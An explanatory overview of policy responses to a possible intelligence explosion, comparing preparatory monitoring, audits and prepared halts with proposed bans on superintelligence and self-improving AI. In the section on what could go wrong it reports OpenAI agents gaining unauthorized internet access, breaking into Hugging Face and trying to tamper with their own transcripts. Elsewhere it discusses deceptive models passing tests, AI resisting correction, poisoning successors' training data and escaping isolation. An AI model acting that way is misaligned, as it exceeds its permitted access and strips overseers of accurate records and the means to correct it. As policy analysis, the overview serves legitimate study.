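# Policy responses to a possible intelligence explosion: precautions versus bans on automation

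## What an intelligence explosion is and what governments could restrict

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems themselves, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by 22 people from universities, policy institutes and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. An explosion could begin if AI systems took over the research that produces better AI systems, including coding, running experiments and training new models. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, but Chan, Winter and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion.

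Such an acceleration could bring medical cures and new technologies forward by years or decades. It would also leave governments less time to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered viruses. Human researchers who no longer did the work might lose the chance and the skill to notice problems. A company or state with a small lead could extend it until no rival, court or parliament could check its power. Chan and colleagues call these effects uncertain. Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to act on the possibility. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom.

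### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

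The argument starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it does not explain how people would build one or how large each later improvement would be. If every generation gained only half as much as the one before, the sequence would level off. The argument also does not give a date. organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his forecast that someone would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century.

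Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Later writers often leave out this condition, which Barrat restores in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction," because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. In 1962 he had also predicted unemployment, but he expected it to come from efficient "low-grade robots" designed by the most intelligent machines. Even in this early version, the machines that threaten human control are different from the ones that take people's jobs.

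### The feedback loop today

The current version of the argument needs only AI systems that are good at AI research, a more modest starting point than Good's machine. It relies on a company being able to copy these systems, unlike its human staff. Training a model, the long computation that produces it, takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). A company that has just trained an automated researcher therefore already owns the hardware to run many copies of it, day and night.

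Suppose that copies of a model take over the work of a company's research engineers. Most of the ideas they test fail, but eventually they find one that halves the computation needed for the same performance. The company can now run twice as many copies on the same chips, or use the freed computing power for a more capable model. Either way, its research capacity has grown without new hires, and it can use that added capacity to look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

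In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a self-sustaining acceleration happens only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a given stock of hardware yields on those tasks. If an AI could not judge which experiment was worth running, even a million copies of it would have to wait for a person to decide. An AI that could do nearly everything but was very expensive to run would have too few copies to change the pace of research.

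Researchers usually use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems building better AI systems. This may not lead to an intelligence explosion, because good ideas become harder to find and experiments use scarce computing time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" even for cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon taper off. A ban based on this broad definition would apply to a programmer at an AI company who uses a coding assistant.

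### Software and hardware

AI systems could speed up AI progress by designing better chips and helping to manufacture more of them. They could also improve the code, training data and methods used on existing chips. An intelligence explosion that needs only these software improvements is called software-driven. Tadepalli defines this strictly as acceleration that sustains itself even though neither the hardware nor the number of human researchers grows.

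The software route could be faster because each cycle of improvement takes less time. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. He shows that progress cannot approach a vertical line on a graph, however large the successive improvements, unless the generation time falls rapidly toward zero. That is very difficult with hardware, because a better chip design has to be manufactured, and factories and data centers take years to build. Developers can use a better training method in the same data center almost as soon as they have tested it.

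However, software has delays too. Chan and colleagues point out that training a leading model can take three months or more, although developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model instead. Ord expects that any explosive growth would probably end once the generation time could shrink no further.

The hardware route is also easier for outsiders to see, because chip factories need building permits, specialized machinery and large supplies of power. A software-driven acceleration could make substantial progress inside existing data centers, with a company using systems it has not released to the public. A halt to new data centers, such as the one in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), would therefore restrain the hardware route much more than the software route. Developers would have less computing power than they had planned,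 but a software-driven explosion by definition doesn't require more than they already have.

### Three different bans

People who call for a "ban on automation" may have any of three prohibitions in mind.

A research-automation ban would prohibit developers from letting AI systems do AI research on their own. For example, an AI company could not leave AI agents to design, run and evaluate training experiments overnight, then start training a successor before any employee arrived in the morning.

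A superintelligence ban would forbid anyone from building AI above a stated level of capability, whether humans or AI did the research. A company could not train a system meant to outperform the best doctors, lawyers and engineers at nearly all their intellectual work, even if humans had written all of its code.

A ban on workplace automation reserves certain jobs for people. For example, a law might require supermarkets to keep cashiers at the tills, or a union contract might require a human driver on every bus.

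A government could adopt any one of these without the others. A supermarket could install self-checkout tills under either of the bans aimed at AI developers, because the tills do no AI research and are not superintelligent. A law protecting cashiers would not affect the AI company's overnight experiments. The company could obey a superintelligence ban while its agents searched for cheaper models below the legal limit. A research-automation ban would slow progress toward superintelligence but not prevent it, because people could continue the research themselves.

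American legislators have drafted versions of the two bans that apply to developers. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from CNBC's reporting. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence.

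Whether the three bans remain distinct in practice depends on how they are drafted. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If courts read the definition that way, a law aimed at future systems would also ban existing tools that relieve people of repetitive office work.

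### From reporting duties to permanent bans

Governments have many options short of prohibition. Ord lists possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, ranging from careful monitoring and human control to monthly limits on capability growth, enforced pauses, and bans on certain approaches. Recent proposals cover most of that range.

The mildest measure is a reporting duty, which requires developers to disclose what they are doing but forbids nothing. The bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill broadly of this kind, would direct a federal testing body to track how well AI systems conduct AI research. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, federal evaluators could request companies' internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

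Audits add an outside check on the figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent examiners could test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or could work inside the company. They compare this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that brings a prepared measure into force. For example, developers might work freely until AI systems were completing a stated share of their research unaided, and then face a stricter duty or a halt. A halt is possible only if the means to carry it out already exist. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act would require leading companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The Department of Homeland Security could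 then order them to use it on models the government considered too dangerous. The bill leaves that decision to officials' judgment instead of tying it to a condition agreed in advance.

Speed limits apply continuously. In the form Chan and colleagues mention, regulators would cap how much capabilities could rise in a given period, and development would continue within that limit.

A pause stops some kind of development for a time. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* quotes an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for at least six months. It also quotes a statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, that supports prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. That prohibition would end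 when its conditions were met rather than on a set date, as would Khanna's proposed ban. Such measures fall between a pause and a permanent ban, because they could become permanent if no one can meet the conditions.

Sanders has asked for both a pause and a permanent ban, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. The bill that followed, from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and model reviews in place. Superintelligence would remain illegal after that, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators.

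The strictness of a measure is separate from its breadth. A permanent ban on one narrow practice can leave developers and users freer than a six-month halt to all advanced training. Strict measures depend on milder ones. An agency can enforce a monthly limit on capability growth only if someone measures capabilities every month, and a ban on automating research needs inspectors who can tell how much of the research AI systems did.

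### Five positions

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before they know whether an explosion will come, by monitoring automated research, developing ways to constrain it and helping society adapt. Sanders, Casar and Khanna want laws prohibiting superintelligence or self-improving models. Others want developers and countries to agree to slow down together. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on the tools this would require, and Anthropic has called for a "brake pedal" (Isidore 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). Advocates of ordinary regulation and resilience doubt that an explosion is close or that it would outpace human institutions, and would focus on the harms of existing AI and on society's defenses. Supporters of limits on workplace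 automation want laws or contracts that reserve certain jobs for people, whether or not AI research accelerates.

Doubters first question the evidence for acceleration. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. In his view, progress on these tasks does not show that AI systems are acquiring the other abilities that research requires, such as recognizing that an approach has failed and starting again.

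Five questions divide these positions:

- How likely is a sharp acceleration once AI systems do most AI research?
- If governments waited for clear signs of one, could they still act in time?
- What would people lose under each kind of ban, from relief from tedious work to earlier medical treatments?
- Can lawmakers define a ban precisely, and can anyone enforce it, at home and abroad?
- How much delay in the benefits of AI is a given reduction in risk worth?

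## The case for preparing now with targeted measures

The most prominent case for early preparation comes from Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They consider an explosion far from certain because scarce computing power or long training runs could prevent one, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. But they argue that laws, institutions and physical defenses can take years to build, so a government that started preparing only after the acceleration had begun would probably finish too late. They therefore want governments to build their tools in advance and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks comes in.

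### What could go wrong

An intelligence explosion would speed up some things more than others. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Chan and colleagues use this example to show how a threat could advance faster than the defense against it even when AI helps with both. They expect less of a mismatch in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both work mostly with software. The order in which capabilities arrive also matters, because a model that can assist with biological weapons might appear before its developer has safeguards good enough to prevent misuse.

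In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the problem by imagining that all the changes of the century after 1925 had happened in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

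Human oversight of AI research could also weaken. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and free researchers to spend more time on review. But it could also widen the gap, because agents produce more code and experiments than people can read, while researchers' skills fade. A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could then "poison" its successors, for example by tampering with their training data.

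Chan and colleagues cite an incident from the summer of 2026 as a warning. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. The incident is relevant because automated research would depend on the same kinds of isolation and record-keeping, but it is not evidence of how likely an explosion is, since these agents were not improving AI.

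The third danger concerns political power. Courts, legislatures and rival states cannot restrain a person or group that can vastly out-think and outmaneuver them. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack or threaten to attack first, possibly before an intelligence explosion had begun. A leader who wants to seize power at home needs officials, soldiers and police to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did more of their work, the leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

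Chan and colleagues argue that the severe outcomes are likely enough to justify urgent work on visibility into automated research, ways to steer it, and preparation for its effects. They acknowledge that events could be milder. AI might surpass people in a few fields long before it did so generally, and slow experiments and supply chains could hold back new technologies. AI could also speed up safety research.

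### Visibility: indicators and auditors

Much of the evidence would appear only inside AI companies. Existing reporting laws mostly do not cover companies' internal use of AI in research or do not specify which figures companies must report. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring leading developers to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors.

A company would have to disclose what share of its research contributions came from AI and how quickly its methods were becoming more efficient. It would also break down its research spending into staff, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers. Economists need this breakdown to estimate whether progress would accelerate or fade. Other reports would cover AI's role in high-stakes research decisions, how people oversaw it, and any incidents.

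Some of these figures are fairly easy to collect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power as examples. Finding out why human or automated reviewers missed past defects takes much more effort. Companies could give governments commercially sensitive figures in confidence, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. No single indicator is enough. If AI were making more high-stakes decisions and its work also contained more defects, that would be more worrying than either trend alone.

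A company could comply by reporting that AI now did all of its research, and carry on the next day.

Independent auditors would check what companies report. Chan and colleagues cite nuclear inspectors and the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, as models for these auditors. A developer would have to open its systems and records to the auditors and might have to keep a new model from its own engineers until an evaluation was complete, but it would still choose its own research projects. The strongest duties would apply only to companies whose systems were at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold, so a hospital or insurer that used their products would not have to report anything.

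### Steering: conditions, speed limits and prepared halts

Reporting and audits reveal a problem but do not give anyone the power to act on it. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments consider safety conditions for continued development or deployment, such as robust monitoring of automated research. For example, a developer that wanted to expand from a thousand automated researchers to a hundred thousand might first have to pass what Chan, Padarath and colleagues call oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its safeguards catch the sabotage. A company that met the conditions could continue automating, so they would make an intelligence explosion safer without necessarily preventing it.

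Under a speed limit, companies would have to test their models regularly and hold back any that had improved too much. Chan and colleagues do not suggest a number for the limit, and they concede that researchers do not yet know how to combine gains in efficiency and capability into one measure of progress. This is a serious practical problem because, if regulators capped only what a single model could do, a company could stay below the cap while making the model more efficient, and so run many more automated researchers on the same chips.

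Governments could also agree with AI companies and data center operators on how to respond to an incident, and work with them to develop ways to pause particular AI research jobs. Operators would need to be able to identify those jobs and stop them separately, so that other work in the same data center, such as a clinic's X-ray analysis, could continue. The pause would not affect research that a company had concealed or moved to another country.

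For some tests and uses of automated researchers, Chan and colleagues suggest isolated environments such as air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems. Isolation makes it harder for an AI system to escape and for thieves to copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Staff would have to move software and results in and out under strict controls. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents used the internet without authorization, suggests that inspectors should test the isolation themselves. Even perfect isolation would not limit how fast research advanced inside the network or what the company's leaders did with the results.

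Some of the steering measures place no requirements on companies. Foreign and defense ministries could share information about incidents, run war games and decide whether they would try to deter another state from scaling up automated research. They could also fund the verification methods that an international agreement would need. Governments could offer tax incentives, prizes or advance market commitments (promises to buy a product once someone has developed it) to encourage safety research or treatments for neglected diseases.

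Chan and colleagues recognize that these powers could delay useful progress, and that a government could use a badly designed power to slow every company except one it favors.

### Adaptation: emergency plans and limits on government

The remaining measures prepare society for an intelligence explosion that governments fail to prevent or decide to allow. Ministries would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and a loss of control over AI. A labor ministry, for example, could decide in advance how to pay benefits if millions lost their jobs within months. A security agency could decide who would contact data centers and which systems to disconnect first. Officials would then have a response ready when a crisis began, though the plans would not prevent one.

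Officials will also need AI to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas cannot easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They suggest that governments revise their rules for buying and using AI and train staff now.

Wider government use of AI makes the danger to checks on power more pressing, so Chan and colleagues also propose safeguards against governments. A ministry could be required to use AI systems that follow the law and to publish key information about them, such as the specifications for how they should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a difficult case in which a president gives an AI system an order that might violate the Constitution. Somebody has to decide beforehand how confident the system must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

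Other branches of government could use their own AI tools to scrutinize the executive. Citizens and civil society groups would get timely access to AI that could help them detect and challenge unlawful uses. These safeguards would do less to restrain a company that kept its best system for itself.

Governments could also fund better medical defenses against AI-assisted biological attacks. This addresses the mismatch between viruses and vaccines, because a government can build vaccine manufacturing capacity before it knows which virus it will face. Most adaptation measures would be useful even if AI progress never accelerated. They place almost no burden on AI developers, but they do not slow an intelligence explosion.

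### Building the ability to regulate first

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) had already made a related argument, that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while building the ability to regulate it competently later. Christoph Winter, one of the 22 authors, wrote it with Charlie Bullock, his colleague at the Institute for Law & AI. They start from the possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what form that change would take, but they expect a technology with major military uses to need some government oversight eventually. Since hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test systems and share information takes years, they conclude that governments should start immediately.

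The approach is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving such a transition would justify the cost of almost any realistic measure, as long as the measure did not obstruct innovation or do other harm. They favor reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government evaluations, better security at AI companies and higher pay for public-sector experts. The burden on developers could be very small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months.

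Winter and Bullock prefer building capacity to writing detailed rules because lawmakers often misjudge how a technology will develop. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. In 2024, California legislators passed a bill, later vetoed, that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading reasoning system. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend that an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition regularly. They also support rules tied to triggers.

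They reject the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might endanger the public until its proponents prove it safe. They argue that this rule would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, because every revolutionary technology carries risks, and that it ignores the harm a prohibition can cause. They object less to the European Union's version, which compares the downsides of regulating with those of not regulating.

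Some scholars defend precaution by arguing that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research if democracies restricted it. They add that AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so a ban could also increase the risk of catastrophe. Since nobody can calculate the balance, they rely on the fact that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long term.

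That pattern is weak evidence about extinction, because people can only observe it in technologies that humanity survived. But the case for building government capacity does not depend on the pattern. Someone who expected AI to do more harm than good would also want expert officials and reliable information. Winter and Bullock make this argument to supporters of stricter rules, and add that their proposals are more likely to become law soon.

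Their essay is more cautious about government power than the later paper. It deliberately leaves out a major expansion of emergency powers, because officials could use them to punish opponents or entrench themselves. A power to halt AI research, if set up in advance, would need strong limits to meet this concern.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

If advanced AI could solve most of the problems it created, governments might only need to make sure that it was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the aims people intended. On this view, no other preparation would stop a misaligned superintelligence from taking over, and an aligned one could help with the remaining problems.

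MacAskill and Moorhouse identify problems that people cannot leave to a future superintelligence, but they agree that some work can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a large investment in searching for drugs by hand will have little lasting value. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late.

Some risks would arrive before superintelligence did. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a government or company. If that group later controlled superintelligence, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

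Other opportunities to prepare disappear early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could last into an intelligence explosion. Treaties take years to negotiate. The politicians and executives in office when an explosion starts could be hard to replace during it. Machine learning researchers can now influence irresponsible employers by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

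Agreements to share power may also be possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Both could gain from a binding agreement today, but once one of them had developed superintelligence, it would have little reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such an agreement binding would be very challenging.

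Advocates of preparing now compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see smoke. Much of this preparation would have little downside if no intelligence explosion came. This argument is strongest for emergency plans, public expertise and conditional rules, which barely affect AI development until someone activates them. It is weaker for safety conditions and strict isolation, which could slow research from the day they took effect.

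MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest slowing the fastest phase of an explosion, through mandatory testing or a large lead for a responsible country. Another of their options is to start the explosion earlier. If developers found more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to find later, and the peak might be less abrupt. A government following this advice would want faster software progress today, which a speed limit could restrict.

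### Are the measures too weak, or too convenient for companies?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the measures in Chan, Padarath and colleagues set no clear point at which automation becomes excessive, so a regulator cannot tell from them when to intervene. It also argues that the measures test whether oversight systems catch sabotage but not whether the company's staff understand the research. A company could therefore pass every check while its employees approved work they could not follow. Auditors could partly address this by asking employees to explain recent changes to a model.

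The lack of thresholds is harder to excuse. Chan and colleagues mostly list options for governments to "consider" and leave a precise definition of an explosion's onset to future research. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer one possible trigger, the point at which AI systems automate half of machine learning researchers' work. Even a rough figure like this would give officials a reason to act before everyone agreed that an explosion was under way. Without one, a government could acquire all the recommended tools and still postpone using them.

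The authors' ties to AI companies raise a different concern. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Dawn Song is both a professor at Berkeley and Meta's vice president of AI research, and that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Companies may benefit from claims that their products will soon become extraordinarily powerful, so Hastings-Woodhouse advises readers to treat insiders' predictions with caution. Companies could also gain from light rules that reassured the public. Winter and Bullock report that OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the basic idea of the Biden-era reporting rule, and that some leading companies have asked for mandatory audits.

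However, most of the paper's authors work at universities and policy institutes, and its main ideas did not originate with the companies. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by two of them (Eth and Davidson, 2025), had already called for monitoring and for strong safeguards before companies automate AI research. The paper also includes measures that could burden developers heavily, such as supervisors inside the company, limits on capability growth and the power to pause their research. The objection would be stronger if companies supported reporting but fought these measures. Lawmakers who adopted only the reporting duties would learn more about an approaching explosion but gain no new power to slow it.

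## The case for banning superintelligence and self-improving AI

Supporters of a ban doubt that preparation is enough, because nobody knows how to control superintelligence. They want to prohibit it before anyone can build it, and some also want to stop AI systems from improving AI. Most would keep the useful AI that people have today.

### Why supporters want to stop early

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that developers have little understanding of how their AI systems work and no robust way to steer them. Companies train a system until its behavior looks right rather than programming its aims directly, so a system that only acts as if it shared its developers' aims could pass the same tests as one that did. A superintelligence with different aims would have a reason to prevent people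 from correcting it, because the correction would interfere with those aims. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

People usually make a dangerous technology safer by learning from its failures. After a plane crash, engineers look for the cause and change the design before they build many more planes. An intelligence explosion would leave much less time for this. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July 2026 break-in by its agents, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is now, those two weeks would bring almost five months' worth of progress. A faulty model might help to train its successors before anyone noticed the fault.

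Some mistakes would also be permanent. Nobody could recall an AI system that had copied itself beyond its owner's control and could outwit the people searching for it. By contrast, legislators can repeal a ban that proves unnecessary, although a repeal would not help someone who had already died of a disease that faster research might have cured.

Supporters of a ban conclude that development has to stop before AI systems take over AI research, while people still set its pace. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot." Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban.

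The evidence for these steps is uneven. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a leading developer could not keep its agents within its limits. It did not show that a superintelligence would try to disempower humanity, a claim for which Barnett and Scher mainly cite earlier papers. The step about speed depends on whether an explosion happens. With gradual progress, developers could correct each generation before building the next, so governments would have less reason to halt development in advance. They would still have some, because gradual progress could also end in a system that nobody could control.

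People who hope AI will solve the safety problem have the most direct reason to oppose a ban. If automated researchers could, within months, find a reliable way to control AI, banning them would prolong the danger. But someone would have to check their work, and a system with hidden aims could produce flawed safety research that looked sound.

### Four possible responses to advanced AI

Barnett and Scher defend a halt partly by comparing it with the alternatives. They describe four ways governments could respond to advanced AI and rate the danger of each.

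In the scenario Barnett and Scher prefer, countries first build an "off switch," meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They later use it to halt frontier AI worldwide until researchers have good grounds for believing that work can resume without a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher expect this could take decades, and they think the world will eventually need to use the switch. Chan and colleagues also want governments to be able to halt AI research, but they leave open whether anyone should use that power.

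In the second scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. Its project would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep its models away from terrorists, avoid building a misaligned system and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. Barnett and Scher think doing all of this is too difficult to gamble on.

A light-touch approach would leave private companies in charge, much as they are now. Barnett and Scher expect companies to release highly capable models openly, which would help people who want to build biological weapons. They doubt that investment in defenses could keep up, or that governments would leave AI to companies once it became important to their militaries.

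In the last scenario, the threat of sabotage by rivals keeps each country from moving too fast. This works only while rivals can see and reach one another's projects, as they probably can when training requires many thousands of chips. Projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that foreign governments couldn't get in. A software-driven explosion could weaken the deterrent, because rivals might not notice it.

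| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" here means that harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship. Barnett and Scher based the ratings on their judgment, and their low ratings for a halt seem to assume that the halt works. They acknowledge separately that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. If one major power ignored the halt, the others could face many of the dangers of a national project with no influence over it.

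### The Sanders and Casar bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. They appear to have narrowed its main definition in between. Their first summary covered AI that could match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so an AI that only equaled people would no longer meet the main definition. A system could also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it was poor at most other work.

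The permanent ban also covers systems well below superintelligence. Citing the bill's text, Reason reports that nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify one's own functions.

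The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the Sanders and Casar bill, without a definition. But the trait concerning AI research makes the bill stricter than a research-automation ban. Under a research-automation ban, a company could keep a highly capable coding model as long as it did not let the model do AI research on its own. Under the bill, which also covers internal deployment, the company could not possess the model even to repair a hospital's software, because the model could still automate research.

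This breadth makes it hard to know what would stay legal. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. A small program that reads X-rays would almost certainly stay legal, but it is much less certain that leading general-purpose models would. Reason objects that the bill would ban existing AI, citing in part the sponsors' own statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI."

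The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each carrying out 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days to do that many. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the bill sets no end date, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

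Any company that built or sold advanced AI after the pause would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence.

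Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms of up to 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty," or forced dissolution. The criminal penalties also cover recklessness, which generally means ignoring a known risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that someone broke the law on purpose. Because the ban covers funding, investors could be liable as well as engineers.

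Sanders and Casar argue they are only holding companies to their word. OpenAI and Meta said in 2025 that they would halt development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor these promises. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' fears, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, calling instead for "a more measured approach."

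The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has little chance of passing the current Republican-controlled Congress, which ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to introduce it again. In November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and called for a "skinny bill" on that subject alone in the new Congress. He thinks it might attract Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, so the narrower one still needs its own definition.

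Campaigners are pursuing similar laws elsewhere. ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Limiting self-improvement until it is safe

Some critics of AI companies would limit recursive self-improvement first and leave superintelligence for later. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) repeats this demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Brakel also wants countries to invest in hardware that could help verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

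A limit of this kind would leave far more legal than the Sanders and Casar bill would. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and doctors and programmers could keep using them. Human researchers could still design more capable systems, perhaps with AI assistants that wrote code under supervision. A government would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow.

Such a limit might be enough for someone who mainly fears a sudden acceleration. It would remove the feedback loop with little effect on people who use AI for other things. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be uncontrollable however quickly it was developed would want more, because the limit would only delay it.

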